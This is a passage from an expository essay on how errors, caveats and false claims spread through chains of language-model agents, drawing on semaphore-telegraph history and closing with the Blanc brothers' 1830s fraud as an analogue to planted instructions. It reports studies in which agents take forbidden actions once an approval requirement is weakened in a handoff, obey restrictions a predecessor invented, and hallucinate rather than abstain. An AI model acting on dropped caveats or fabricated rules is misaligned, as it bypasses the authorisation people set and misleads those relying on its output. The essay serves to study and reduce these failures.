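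With agents, the error rate can also depend on how a designer divides the work. Language models often make more mistakes as their input gets longer, so adding relays can reduce the total number of errors by giving each agent less to read. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, 2026) illustrates this with invented figures for an agent that works through a ledger one transaction at a time. Its error rate rises from about 1% at the start to 5% by the 22nd transaction and 19% by the hundredth. At those rates, a single agent would complete 100 transactions without an error about once in 50,000 attempts.

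Suppose instead that twenty agents handle five transactions each, and each starts from a short summary by the previous agent. Even with a 2% loss at every handoff, the chance of success rises to about 16%. With a hundred agents handling one transaction each, it falls back to 5%, because there are now 99 handoffs. When Anchan and Sen ran a real version of the task with one model, the chain of five-step agents beat the single agent at 20, 50 and 100 steps. A handoff can't add information, but it can still help if it gives the next agent less to read.

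The formula also assumes that errors are independent. Suppose that operators make no mistakes on nine days out of ten, but miscopy one signal in a hundred on the tenth day because of haze. The average is still one in a thousand, but 90% of dispatches now arrive intact instead of 58%, because the errors are concentrated in the few dispatches sent on hazy days. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* states the general result that if agents tend to fail together, the chance that none fails is at least as high as the formula gives.

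Without checks, fewer than one dispatch in two hundred would arrive intact on the hazy days, and haze would also make the checks worse. If checks still caught 95% of errors on those days, 76% of dispatches would arrive intact, but if they caught only half, 7% would. *Correlated errors* are mistakes that several relays tend to make on the same items. They do the most harm when the relay that checks a message has the same weakness as the relay that wrote it. Agents built on the same model may well share weaknesses in this way.

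Correlation also weakens the evidence from separate chains that agree. Prevost and Lhuilier calculated that a story that arrives through two independent chains of two witnesses each can be more credible than the word of a single witness, provided each witness is reliable more than about five times in six. If each witness is reliable nine times in ten, the story has a 95% probability of being true when the two chains agree, compared with 90% from a single witness. But if both chains started with the same mistaken witness, their agreement would show only that they had repeated him faithfully.

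Finally, the formula counts a dispatch with one wrong signal as a complete failure. Hooper distinguished slips of the pen from errors that change the meaning. If only one error in ten changed the meaning, 95% of the dispatches in the first example would arrive with their meaning intact. Errors in Chappe's code were more likely to change the meaning than that, but a recipient who needed only one word had much better odds than one who needed the whole dispatch. Each word took two signals, so with 15 stations it depended on 30 copyings and would arrive correctly 97% of the time.

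In a chain of agents, the harm an error does can also depend on where it occurs, because later agents may build on it, as they did with the Boeing figure. In the failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, the first fault typically came 18% of the way through, so most of the run came after it. The 18% figure probably places the faults somewhat too early, because the model that read the records was looking for the earliest fault that led to the failure, and some runs continued long after they had gone wrong.

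## What happens to a text that language models pass on

To study how texts change as they pass between language models, researchers often use a version of the children's game of telephone. They give a text to a model with an instruction such as "rephrase this", pass the output to a fresh copy of the model with the same instruction, and repeat this up to a hundred times. The results depend heavily on the instruction, and some of the best-known results come from outdated models.

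### A hundred round trips

In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had models translate English texts into another language and back a hundred times. The 450 texts were 100 to 200 words long and came from book summaries, film scripts and BBC news.

One news story was originally about a lorry driver who was fined after slabs fell off his lorry on a bend and wrote off a passing car worth £50,000. After ten round trips through Thai, it was about a bus fined $50,000 because a large rock had come off it. After fifty, the bus was receiving $50,000 in compensation, and after a hundred the money went to a small car. The figure of 50,000 survived throughout, so a check that only searched for the number would have missed its change from the value of a car to a fine and then to compensation.

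Mohamed and colleagues measured the loss of facts with FActScore. In this method, a language model splits a text into single statements and checks each one against a reference, here the original text. The score is the share of these statements that the original supports, so a model loses no points for leaving facts out.

The table shows how fast this score fell, on average, for the news articles, using two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B.

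| Other language | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| French | 0.004 | 0.007 |
| German | 0.005 | 0.011 |
| Dutch | 0.005 | 0.011 |
| Vietnamese | 0.008 | 0.027 |
| Chinese | 0.011 | 0.024 |
| Thai | 0.018 | 0.038 |

These rates help rank the chains, but they can't be steady losses per round trip, because at 0.038 a round, a score that started at 1 would reach zero within 27 rounds. Mohamed and colleagues think that languages similar to English do less damage, and that the models had probably seen too little of the others in training. A shared alphabet isn't enough to prevent this damage, since Vietnamese also uses Latin letters.

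In a second experiment, Llama or Mistral, chosen at random, did each translation. With Thai, the rate was 0.035, nearly as bad as Mistral alone and about twice as bad as Llama alone. With French, it was 0.007, the same as Mistral alone. The mixed chains therefore did about as well as the weaker model alone. Similarly, smoke in a single valley could disrupt a whole semaphore line.

The third experiment sent each text through several languages before it returned to English. With French and Thai and the same two models, the score fell to 0.063 after ten rounds. Adding a third model, Gemma 2 9B, gave 0.075, and adding Chinese and German instead gave 0.054. Nearly all the damage came in these first ten rounds, and all three chains ended at 0.04 after a hundred. By the tenth round, the four-language chain had made 50 translations and the others 30, so its lower score at that point may only reflect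 the extra translations.

All three models were small even by 2025 standards, and much better translators have replaced them, so the rates are a poor guide to how much a current pipeline would lose.

### Temperature and instructions

A language model writes one word, or piece of a word, at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next piece, and the program running it picks one at random according to those probabilities. *Temperature* is a setting, T, that controls how often the program picks a piece other than the most probable one. Before picking, the program replaces each probability p with p^(1/T) and rescales the results so they add up to 1.

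Suppose the model gives "fined" a probability of 80%, "punished" 15% and "charged" 5%. At T = 1, the program uses these probabilities unchanged. At T = 0.5, it squares and rescales them, so "fined" rises to 96%, "punished" falls to 3% and "charged" falls to less than half a percent. As T approaches zero, the program picks "fined" almost every time.

Low temperature helped a good deal in a smaller test in which Llama repeatedly translated 30 news articles into French and back. At a temperature near zero, the factual score dipped slightly in the first two round trips and then held steady. At a temperature of 1, it was still falling after a hundred round trips. One article reported that the football body UEFA had fined the English and Irish associations after crowds booed their anthems. The final version kept this account at the near-zero temperature. At 0.75, it described the anthems themselves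 as offensive, and at 1 it mentioned only unspecified "incidents" before the match.

The score probably held steady because a model at almost zero temperature gives the same output whenever it receives the same input. Once a round trip returns its input unchanged, every later round trip will too. The repetition also preserves any mistake from the first two rounds. Most of the distortion in this test was avoidable, at least for a task as close to copying as translation into French and back, although Mohamed and colleagues call distortion unavoidable.

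Llama also preserved more facts with the strictest of three prompts. The loosest was only a request for a translation, while the strictest included an instruction not to add, omit or modify any detail.

*The PIMMUR Principles* (2026), a critique of studies that simulate human societies with language models, tested how much of the result comes from the prompt. It repeated an earlier rumour experiment in which 15 agents in a line passed on a message. Each of three instructions was tested on 100 chains, five for each of 20 starting texts. The first instruction, as in the earlier experiment, told agents to relay the message as accurately as possible. The second did not mention accuracy, and the third told them to be as inaccurate as possible.

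Without the request for accuracy, the messages lost their resemblance to the original significantly faster. The rumours in the earlier experiment therefore stayed faithful partly because of its prompt. This is a problem for a researcher who wants to know how rumours spread among people, but someone building a pipeline can easily add the request to help preserve messages.

*The PIMMUR Principles* also reports no significant difference between not mentioning accuracy and asking for inaccuracy, but the p-value of 0.079 is weak evidence that the two are equivalent. The agents ran on a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo from January 2024, and newer models may well relay a message carefully without any reminder.

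### Drift towards a preferred form

If a hundred semaphore lines carried the same dispatch, their operators would make different mistakes, and comparing the results would show which signals were right. Language models often change a text in the same direction, so a hundred chains can produce the same distortion, which comparing their results would not reveal.

Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, applied this idea to language models. They passed 20 human-written texts along chains of 50 steps, five times each, with six models. The models had to rephrase the text, take inspiration from it or continue it. At every step, the researchers measured how rude, positive, long and hard to read the text was. Texts that began with very different values on these measures often ended with similar ones. The researchers call the value towards which texts move an *attractor*,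 a term from research on how stories and customs change as people pass them on.

To find an attractor, they compared each text's value at the start, x, with its value after 50 steps, and fitted a straight line:

value after 50 steps = a + s·x

If s is 0, all texts end at the same value. If s is between 0 and 1, further chains would bring them ever closer to the attractor, a/(1 − s), and 1 − s measures the strength of the pull. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a is 9 and s is 0.25 for reading difficulty in years of schooling. The attractor is then 12 years. A children's story at 8 and a scientific abstract at 20 would move to 11 and 14 after 50 steps, and to 11.75 and 12.5 after 100.

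In the experiment, rudeness disappeared fastest. GPT-3.5 tended to shorten texts, while GPT-4o mini tended to lengthen them. The pull toward a model's own tendencies was strongest when it continued a text and weakest when it rephrased one, so these tendencies had more effect in freer tasks. A higher temperature also strengthened the pull, except when the model continued a text, a task that already gave it plenty of freedom.

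A model's output after one step sometimes poorly predicted its output after many. When the models took inspiration from a text, Mistral 7B's output was less rude than Llama 3 8B's after one step, but Llama's was much less rude than Mistral's after nine. Someone who wanted the less rude model for a long chain would have chosen Mistral if they had compared only the first outputs.

Drift slows as the text approaches the form the model tends to produce, whereas errors along a semaphore line compound. A text that has stopped changing may look reliable when it has only become typical of the model's output. A later relay that uses the same model won't undo the drift.

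Newer models have replaced all the ones in this study, and they may produce texts of a different length or tone. But the general pattern has also appeared in at least one newer model.

### Doubts and percentages go first

In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) ran 100 separate chains of 100 steps each with Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash. Google has since replaced this model, but it is far stronger than the models of 2024. Each agent had to share with the next "the important parts" of what it had received. The starting text was an invented 195-word news article about a city's plan to renovate its libraries, and Ghafouri and Ferrara tracked 26 of its details through the chains.

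On average 8.8 details survived, and most of the losses came in the first 20 steps. The article shrank to about 50 words. The city's name survived in every chain, but only 35% of the dates and 30% of the vote counts did. Percentages, quotations and expressions of doubt, such as a councilman's warning that the budget was "likely to increase", fared even worse and typically disappeared within one to three steps. An automatic comparison of meaning still gave the final text a similarity of 0.78 to the original, so similarity scores, which *The PIMMUR Principles* also relied on, can miss a great deal of the loss.

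The prompt must explain much of this. An agent asked to pick out the important parts of a text will leave things out, and the next agent will do the same to what remains. Zeng's strong model, which was asked to pass on the complete brief, lost very little. Few real pipelines summarise a text a hundred times, but even a short pipeline would lose doubts that disappear within three steps.

Ghafouri and Ferrara tested whether texts sound more certain as their doubts disappear. They wrote ten versions of a paragraph on artificial sweeteners, ranging from extremely tentative to one that called its claims a "mathematical fact". The versions began between 2.4 and 7.2 on a certainty scale from 0 to 10, and after 100 steps all ten had moved to about 4.4. The cautious versions had become more confident and the boastful ones less confident, so a reader at the end of the chain could no longer tell how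 sure the original writer had been.

Readers found the relayed texts more credible than the originals. About 200 people read either the original paragraphs or versions that had gone through the chain, and rated their credibility on a seven-point scale. The tentative text scored 3.8 in the original and 4.4 after relaying, and the boastful text rose from 3.4 to 4.3. Some of this increase may be justified, because both originals were written in a rather odd style. But in a similar test with the library article, people answered 81% of factual questions correctly after reading the original and 42% after reading the relayed version.

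*LProp* (2026) points out that when a handoff keeps a result but drops its uncertainty, later steps may treat a tentative judgment as reliable. Adding a confidence score may not preserve enough of that uncertainty. The next agent can see from a score of 70% that the result is in doubt, but not what the other possibilities were, so it has no alternatives to reconsider if new evidence arrives.

### Requirements that fade or appear

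When one agent weakens or drops a caveat in a handoff, the next agent can take an action that the caveat should have prevented. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a reviewing agent finds that nobody has given the security approval needed to send a document to a vendor. The handoff describes the approval as a formality that can follow later, and the next agent sends the document.

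Sun and colleagues tested several ways of writing the handoff in invented office tasks, always after the reviewer had spotted the problem. When the handoff stated the requirement in full, no agent took the forbidden action. A light summary weakened the requirement in 25% of runs, but again no agent took the forbidden action. A "normal" handoff, as they call it, weakened the requirement every time, and the next agent took the forbidden action in 54% of runs. In a larger set of tests, compression over several hops weakened 97.2% of the requirements.

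These rates are probably much higher than in ordinary use. Sun and colleagues told the acting agent to treat the handoff as authoritative and not to stop because of a caveat alone. They also had a model simulate the several hops in a single response. The evidence for the repair is more convincing because the tests used the same damaged handoffs. Restoring the full requirement reduced forbidden actions from 85% to none. Telling the acting agent to check its authorisation reduced them to 1.6%, but left the damaged text for any later agent to read.

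Summaries can also add requirements. An agent on a long task eventually runs out of room for its history, so it writes a summary and continues from that. Coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex do this automatically. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (Chu, 2026) compared such summaries with a record of what the agent was allowed to do. With two small open models, 1.2% and 2.4% of summaries contained a restriction that the record did not support, and 0.1% and 1.3% contained a false permission. Larger models can also make up restrictions. Chu cites an OpenAI report of an agent that obeyed restrictions its predecessor had invented.

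In one of Chu's tasks, a man named Ben Mehta approved a renaming and withdrew his approval two steps later. The summary listed the approval as still valid, with a condition attached, and the next agent went ahead with the renaming in two of four runs. When Chu replaced the sentence about the approval with neutral filler, the agent did not go ahead in any run.

The invented restrictions came partly from the agents' standing instructions, which included the sentence "Some actions need approval." When Chu replaced it with a sentence explaining where requirements come from, the share of summaries with an unsupported restriction fell from 1.8% to 0.3% on new tasks.

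### Summaries of summaries

*Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026) provides the best evidence on current models. Liu built 56 small text games with hidden rules. An agent that knows nothing about a game nearly always fails, but one that reads a 300-character statement of the rules nearly always wins, so a note of that length can hold everything an agent needs to win.

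Eight agents played a game in turn, each leaving a 300-character note for the next. For comparison, a single agent played all eight times and remembered everything. The chain did worse than the single agent with all six models. With OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the strongest of them, agents in the second half of the chain reached the goal in 65% of games, against 82% for the single agent. Depending on the model, the chain lost between 19% and 48% of what the single agent had gained from experience.

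Liu then varied what the agents could read, using the ten games in which another OpenAI model, GPT-6.1 Sol, had lost most. Scores run from 0 to 5:

| What the playing agent had | Score |
|---|---|
| A note based on the previous note and one game | 1.65 |
| A note of the same length based on the record of all earlier games | 3.47 |
| The full record itself | 4.29 |
| Its own memory of all the games | 4.24 |

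Changing agents did not lower performance, since a new agent with the full record did as well as one that had played every game. Shortening the record to 300 characters lowered performance somewhat, but writing each note from the previous note lowered it by more than twice as much.

A better prompt made little difference here, unlike in the translation chains. Asking agents to revise the inherited note raised the score only to 1.98, and asking for a ledger of what they had confirmed, ruled out and left open lowered it to 1.57. Letting them write 1,500 characters raised it to 3.83. Liu's explanation is that some rules become clear only after several games. An agent that has seen one puzzling event doesn't know that it matters and leaves it out of the note, so the next agent can't connect it with one of its own.

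The games are artificial, and Liu does not claim that the losses would be as large in real work. But they show that a strong model can lose information even when there is room for it and the prompt is sensible. The agents were also better at preserving statements than at correcting them. With GPT-6.1 Sol, a correct rule was still correct in the next note 89% of the time. A wrong rule reappeared 60% of the time, and the next agent corrected it 16% of the time.

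## How a false claim gains credibility from agent to agent

A false claim can look better supported after a handoff, because the next agent has calculated with it, explained it or approved it. In Singh and Pawar's Boeing example, where a wrong cost ended up in an approved report, each later agent made the error less likely to be caught.

### One wrong cost in four steps

The research agent's figure of $71.2 billion was about $8 billion too high, but a reader with Boeing's accounts could have checked it by looking up a single line.

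The analyst's 8.3% rise was harder to check, because a reader needs the costs for both years to redo the calculation and can't get either from the percentage alone. The example's numbers may be simplified, but an 8.3% rise to $71.2 billion implies a cost of about $65.7 billion the year before. The true cost of $63.1 billion would then have been a fall of 4%, but the analyst reported a rise because they had calculated correctly from a false figure.

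The writing agent's sentence about supply chain disruptions combined a figure from the research agent, a calculation by the analyst and an explanation the writing agent had added, and a reader could not tell which was which. The sentence had lost the claim's *provenance*, the record of where it came from and who changed it on the way. The explanation also made the number more believable. Someone who checked the explanation would probably find true reports of supply chain trouble, and might take them as support for the 8.3%.

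The reviewing agent's approval removed no evidence from the text, but it gave the next reader a reason not to look for any.

The finished report still included the $71.2 billion figure, so anyone who checked the accounts could have caught the error. That would have been harder if the writing agent had kept only the percentage.

### How many planted errors the checks caught

Singh and Pawar measured this loss with 140 questions about real company filings. All four agents ran on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, and only the research agent worked from the filings. As soon as it had finished, a program changed two or three of its numbers per question, which made 346 planted errors in all. The program moved dollar amounts by 15% to 40% and percentages by 3 to 12 points. (The Boeing figure is only 12.8% too high, so it may be an illustration rather than one of the 346.)

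Singh and Pawar then checked each agent's output in two ways. They told a judge model, the larger GPT-4o, also from 2024, to act as a financial auditor and flag suspicious claims, but gave it no sources. They also used a simple program to compare the numbers in the output with the reference answers, the supporting passages and the research agent's original text.

| Text after | Judge caught | Number matcher caught | At least one caught |
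|---|---|---|---|
| Research agent | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
| Analyst | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
| Writer | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
| Reviewer | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

More than half of the decline in the judge's performance occurred at the analyst stage, where the analyst turned figures into calculations. The reviewer had little effect on either instrument. By the end, both instruments missed the same 23.7% of the errors.

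Some of those errors may no longer have been in the report. The writer had 300 to 500 words and must have omitted some numbers, and neither instrument could flag a number that had been left out. In another of Singh and Pawar's pipelines, which used Gemini 2.5 Flash and had no checks, 97% of the planted errors were present after the research agent's step and 61% in the final report. Omitting a wrong figure does less harm than printing it, but a conclusion drawn from it can remain in the report.

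Singh and Pawar also write that every planted error was detectable at the first stage, but their table gives 97.7%. Their breakdown supports the weaker claim that at least one instrument caught each error at some stage. About 70% of the errors were caught at all four stages, so most never became invisible.

Singh and Pawar don't give the judge's false-alarm rate, so its results are hard to interpret. A judge that flagged every number would catch every error but be useless, because it would flag the correct numbers too.

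They also tried other models as judges of the research agent's text, where the errors were easiest to find:

| Judge | Released | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 2024 | 51.4% |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 72.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2025 | 72.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 2025 | 75.7% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 2026 | 87.0% |

Stronger models than these are now in use, but Singh and Pawar argue that no judge can get close to 100% without the sources, because it can only assess whether a number is plausible. Their results by type of error support this. Qwen3.5 caught 98% of the wrong percentages, many of which were absurd, but only 86% of the wrong dollar amounts. A cost that is 13% too high is believable for a company like Boeing.

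The argument is sound for a figure that fits everything the judge knows, but it doesn't show how common such figures are. A strong model may remember the real accounts from its training, or notice that a changed number is inconsistent with the unchanged ones around it. Real hallucinations may fit the surrounding numbers better than planted errors do, and so be harder to catch. Singh and Pawar project from GPT-4o's decline that Qwen3.5 would catch only 60% to 65% of errors in the final report. In their measurements, comparing numbers with the sources at every handoff removed far more errors than doing so only at the end.

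### When later agents correct an error

Later agents did better in a June 2026 experiment. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) had 500 chains of two or three agents answer questions on ten subjects, from photosynthesis to the Roman Empire. Every agent saw the original question and everything the earlier agents had written.

The researchers split each answer into single claims and scored them from 0 (supported) to 1 (hallucinated), using a set of reference facts and a language model as judge. In chains of three, the average score fell from 0.422 for the first agent to 0.272 for the last. The researchers also followed individual claims from one agent to the next:

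| What happened to the claim | Share |
|---|---|
| The next agent corrected it | 35.2% |
| It stayed wrong | 21.3% |
| It became less wrong | 19.4% |
| It disappeared | 11.4% |
| It became more wrong | 7.3% |
| It was true, and the next agent spoiled or dropped it | 3.8% |
| It turned into a different claim | 1.6% |

Corrections were therefore much more common than growth like that in the Boeing example. But a separate measure of factual accuracy fell from 0.789 to 0.769 over the same three agents. A single agent scored 0.792, and one that could look up documents scored 0.815. The extra agents seem to have removed some true claims along with the doubtful ones.

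Another reason to be careful with the falling hallucination score is that the scoring treats a claim as unsupported if it isn't similar enough to any reference fact. An agent can therefore lower its score by cutting true but unusual details.

The chains also switched models from one agent to the next. Jamshidi and colleagues report the same average score, to six decimal places, for Llama 3 70B as for third agents, and the same average for GPT-5.3 as for first agents. It looks as if GPT-5.3 always went first and Llama 3 always went third. In separate runs with other orders, chains that ended with GPT-5.3 had final scores of 0.326 and 0.338. These are worse than the scores of chains that ended with Llama 3 but better than the 0.418 that GPT-5.3 averaged when it went first, so the position in the chain probably matters too. It is still odd that Llama 3, a model from 2024, did so much better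 than GPT-5.3.

I would expect correction to be easier here than in the Boeing example, whatever the exact numbers.

Most language models can correctly state where photosynthesis takes place, so each agent could compare the text it received with what it had learned in training. Few could state one company's costs for one year to the nearest billion. Jamshidi and colleagues list chains with planted errors among their tests but report no results for them. Those results would have allowed a closer comparison.

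In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when some agents have error-free material. They used questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles, six arrangements of agents, and three Qwen models from 2024 and 2026. They either put a factual error in the input that all the agents shared or gave it to a single agent.

When all the agents received the error, accuracy fell by an average of 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model. When only one did, it fell by about 2 to 4. Part of this gap is expected because fewer agents had the error, but it also suggests that agents with clean material can often outweigh or correct one that has been misled. Using a larger model did not protect against a shared error. The largest of the three started with the highest accuracy but still lost between 21 and 33 points.

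### Predicting how far an error will travel

Yu and colleagues also built a model called REPA, which predicts how much a planted error will change a system's final output. They run each question with and without the error, and a language model scores how much each agent's input and output differ between the two runs. REPA uses these scores to estimate how strongly each agent responds to a change in its input, then combines the estimates along the chain.

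Suppose, with invented numbers, that three agents in a chain pass on 90%, 50% and 80% of any change they receive. Then 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 36% of the original change reaches the end. REPA's actual model tracks four kinds of error at once, including factual errors and irrelevance, and allows one kind to turn into another. If an error can reach the final agent by several routes, REPA adds up the contributions from each route.

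REPA is good at ranking. Across different arrangements and errors, its predicted order had a correlation of 0.84 with the order Yu and colleagues measured, where 1 is a perfect match. A simpler method that ignored the agents in between scored 0.47. REPA was much worse at predicting the size of a change. On a scale from 0 to 1, it was off by about 0.23 on average, compared with 0.25 for the simpler method. A designer could use REPA to tell which of two pipelines is more fragile, but not how often either would fail.

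It also measures change rather than truth. If the run without the planted error was already wrong, REPA still treats it as the reference.

*Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Ganguly, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2026) estimates, after a run has finished, how likely it is that the final agent was wrong. In the closest earlier method, a riskier sender could never lower the receiver's estimated risk. The paper's model, IE-Prop, drops this restriction because a receiver that spots and corrects a mistake may be more reliable than its own uncertainty suggests.

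For a chain in which each agent reads one predecessor, IE-Prop calculates

log-odds of error = b + (1 − r) × d₀ + r × d₁

Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, so 0 means a 50% chance of error and a negative value means a lower chance. Here b comes from the receiver's own uncertainty, and r is the estimated chance that the sender was wrong. d₀ is the effect the exchange would have on the receiver's risk if the sender was right, and d₁ is the effect if the sender was wrong. The model calculates both from the text of the exchange.

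With invented values of b = −1, d₀ = −1 and d₁ = 1.5, the receiver's risk is 18% if the sender has a 20% chance of being wrong, and 50% if the sender has an 80% chance. If the text shows the receiver rejecting the sender's answer, and d₁ is −0.5 instead, the receiver's risk is only 17% even when the sender has an 80% chance of being wrong. The receiver's risk then serves as r for the next agent in the chain.

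Ganguly and colleagues tested how well IE-Prop's risk estimates separate wrong final answers from right ones. They measured the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher risk estimate than a randomly chosen right one, which is 50% for guessing. In sequential chains, IE-Prop averaged 65.5%, and 63.1% when it ignored risk from more than one step back. Across all three arrangements they tested, it beat the earlier method by about 5 points on average. The estimates are useful for choosing which answers to check first, but far from good enough for deciding which to trust. The tests used only small Qwen3 models from 2025, with at most 4 billion parameters.

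IE-Prop's two effects don't measure how often agents spread or correct errors. When Ganguly and colleagues told the model which senders had been right, its predictions in two of the three arrangements were worse than when they told it the opposite. Extra training fixed this but hardly changed the accuracy of the risk estimates.

### What an approval is worth

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which an approval should raise confidence in a claim. Let p be the chance that the claim is true before the review, t the share of true claims that the reviewer approves, and f the share of false claims that the reviewer approves. After one approval, the chance that the claim is true is

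p × t / (p × t + (1 − p) × f)

Assume that a claim starts out 80% likely to be true, and that a reviewer approves 95% of true claims and 49% of false ones. The 49% is close to the share of errors that GPT-4o missed in Singh and Pawar's final reports, but they had told it to look for errors, so an ordinary reviewing agent might miss more.

Out of 1,000 such claims, 800 are true and 200 are false. The reviewer approves 760 of the true ones and 98 of the false ones, so an approved claim is 89% likely to be true. What further approvals add depends on whether the reviewers make their mistakes independently:

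| Approvals | Independent reviewers | Reviewers who always agree |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89% | 89% |
| 2 | 94% | 89% |
| 3 | 97% | 89% |

Three independent reviewers let through 686 true claims and about 24 false ones. If the reviewers always agree, the second and third approve exactly what the first did, and all 98 false claims remain. A reader who sees three approvals and assumes they are independent expects about 3 false claims in every hundred approved, but gets 11. This is the simplest form of trust accumulation, in which the first approval is some evidence that a claim is true and the other two add to the reader's confidence without adding evidence.

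Real reviewers are probably somewhere in between, because their errors are often correlated. If the second and third reviewers repeat the first one's verdict half the time and otherwise judge independently, three approvals give 92%.

Even the first approval can be worthless. The Boeing reviewer checked only whether the report was consistent, and a false report can be as consistent as a true one. When t and f are equal, the probability that the claim is true stays at 80% however many reviewers approve it. If a reviewer instead checked the accounts and approved only 10% of false claims, a single approval would raise that probability to 97%, as much as three independent approvals from the weaker reviewers.

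The claim also changes along the chain. The writing agent's sentence is true only if the cost, the growth rate and the explanation are all correct. Suppose the cost is 80% likely to be right, the growth rate 95% likely if the cost is right, and the explanation 70% likely if both are. The sentence is then 53% likely to be true. One approval at the assumed rates raises this to 69%, which is still less than the 80% for the unreviewed cost figure alone.

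### How often the first agent guesses

The 80% starting point depends on the agent that makes the claim, especially on what it does when it doesn't know the answer. Leading models differ greatly in this. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), a test of factual knowledge from Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, includes a "hallucination rate". This is the share of wrong answers among all the questions that a model didn't answer correctly, including those it answered partially or declined to answer.

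Two versions of Google's Gemini 4 have the lowest rate, at 4%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, at 79%, and a net score of 67. If the net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, as its description suggests, about 12% of Claude's answers were wrong, more than half of the 21% it didn't get right.

Rates can also change quickly between models from the same company. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a rate of 51% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures come from an earlier version of the test, so they aren't exactly comparable with those for Claude and Gemini. When it introduced the test, Artificial Analysis (2025) pointed out that grading without a penalty for wrong answers rewards models for attempting every question, which gives companies a reason to train them to do so.

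In a pipeline, the accuracy of the answers the first agent gives matters more than how many questions it can answer. Based on the figures above, about 87% of the answers Claude gave were right, leaving partial answers aside. A hypothetical model that knew only 60% of the answers, but guessed wrongly on 4% of the rest, would be right in 97% of the answers it gave. It would leave many more questions unanswered, but later agents would have fewer false claims to build on.

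The test measures what models can recall, so an agent that can read a company's accounts should need to guess much less. Even if an agent reports that it can't find a figure, later agents may not pass that on. In Ghafouri and Ferrara's chains, expressions of doubt typically disappeared within three steps.

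## Falsified messages: the Bordeaux fraud and planted instructions between agents

A relay can also falsify a message on purpose, or carry something another person has hidden in it. The best-known case on the Chappe network ran from 1834 to 1836. François and Joseph Blanc, brothers who traded government bonds in Bordeaux, bribed telegraph staff to learn Paris prices before their competitors. The government's dispatches still arrived correctly.

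### How the fraud worked

News of the Paris bond market took several days to reach Bordeaux by mail coach. A trader who had it earlier could buy before a rise or sell before a fall. The telegraph was closed to private messages, so the Blancs hid theirs inside the government's:

1. An accomplice in Paris watched the bond market. When the price moved by more than an agreed amount, he posted a small parcel to Tours, about 200 km to the south-west.
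2. The parcel held gloves, socks or neckties, with a letter that called them samples. The type of item showed whether bonds had risen or fallen, and its colour showed by how much.
3. While sending a government dispatch on towards Bordeaux, a bribed operator at Tours added a false signal that stood for the news. He followed it with the service signal for cancelling the previous signal.
4. The operators between Tours and Bordeaux copied both signals.
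5. Outside Bordeaux, a former telegraph operator watched one of the towers through a telescope, saw the false signal and told the Blancs.
6. The official who decoded the dispatch in Bordeaux deleted the false signal, as the correction required, and delivered the government's message unchanged.

The outline of the story comes from *The crooked timber of humanity*, a 2017 essay by the historian of technology Tom Standage, which calls the fraud the world's first cyberattack. The details about the parcels come from the *Journal des débats*, a Paris newspaper that reported the indictment on 29 January 1837. A reader summarised that report in a comment on *1834* (Schneier, 2018), a post on Schneier's security blog that quotes Standage's story.

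The news travelled only part of the way by telegraph. *The First Telecom Scam* (Cofer, 2025) puts the normal journey at around four days, and Sophos, a security company, gives the distance as 500 km. At a steady pace, the parcel would have reached Tours after about a day and a half, and the towers could have covered the rest within an hour or so. The Blancs would then have been more than two days ahead of the coach. Standage writes that the signal gave the previous day's market movement, so the parcels may have travelled faster than this.

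A day without a signal usually meant that the market had hardly moved, but it could also mean that fog had stopped the line or that the government had sent nothing to Bordeaux that day.

The operator at Tours and the man with the telescope could add their own message without the code book, so the secrecy of the code did not stop them. They only had to agree on what a few shapes meant and know what a correction looked like.

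One of Schneier's readers asked why the next tower did not drop the false signal. By the time an operator saw the correction, he had already passed on the signal it cancelled. To remove the error, he would have had to hold every signal until he saw the next one. At twenty seconds a signal, this would have delayed a dispatch by about ten minutes over thirty towers. The service therefore let errors travel with their corrections and left officials with the code book to remove both.

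### Why the brothers chose Tours

The director at Tours decoded and corrected dispatches, so he would have deleted the false signal if an operator nearer Paris had added it. The Blancs therefore had to send their news past his office by post and have it added to the line on the other side.

Cofer gives a different explanation, that Tours lay just beyond a checking station outside Paris. The newspaper's version is more convincing because it agrees with the Association Musée du Génie's description of the director's work at Tours.

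Tours probably had another advantage. An operator normally watched the next tower for a copy of his own signal, and would have noticed one he had not sent. But the staff at Tours took in the dispatch and sent it out again as a new transmission, so the operator on the Paris side had nothing to compare it with. Beyond Tours, every operator checked that the next man had copied the false signal correctly, so the procedure for catching errors helped the Blancs' message arrive intact.

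It is less clear why nobody removed the false signals between Tours and Bordeaux, which are about 300 km apart. Selin's figure of a divisional station at every tenth to fifteenth tower would put a couple more on that stretch, and their staff would have deleted the signals if they had corrected dispatches as the director at Tours did. Perhaps the line had no divisional stations there, or perhaps their staff passed routine traffic through without decoding it.

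### Payments, discovery and trial

According to the newspaper summary, two employees at Tours took part. Each received 1,500 francs for joining, 150 francs a month, and 20 francs for every message. Their official pay was 1.50 francs a day, less than the 1.60 francs it cost to post a parcel.

The accomplice in Paris sent 121 parcels. A man who took part for the full two years and collected the bonus for every parcel would have made 7,520 francs, nearly seven times his official pay for that time. These are the prosecution's figures, and some parcels may never have led to a signal. Cofer writes that the brothers made millions, but gives no source.

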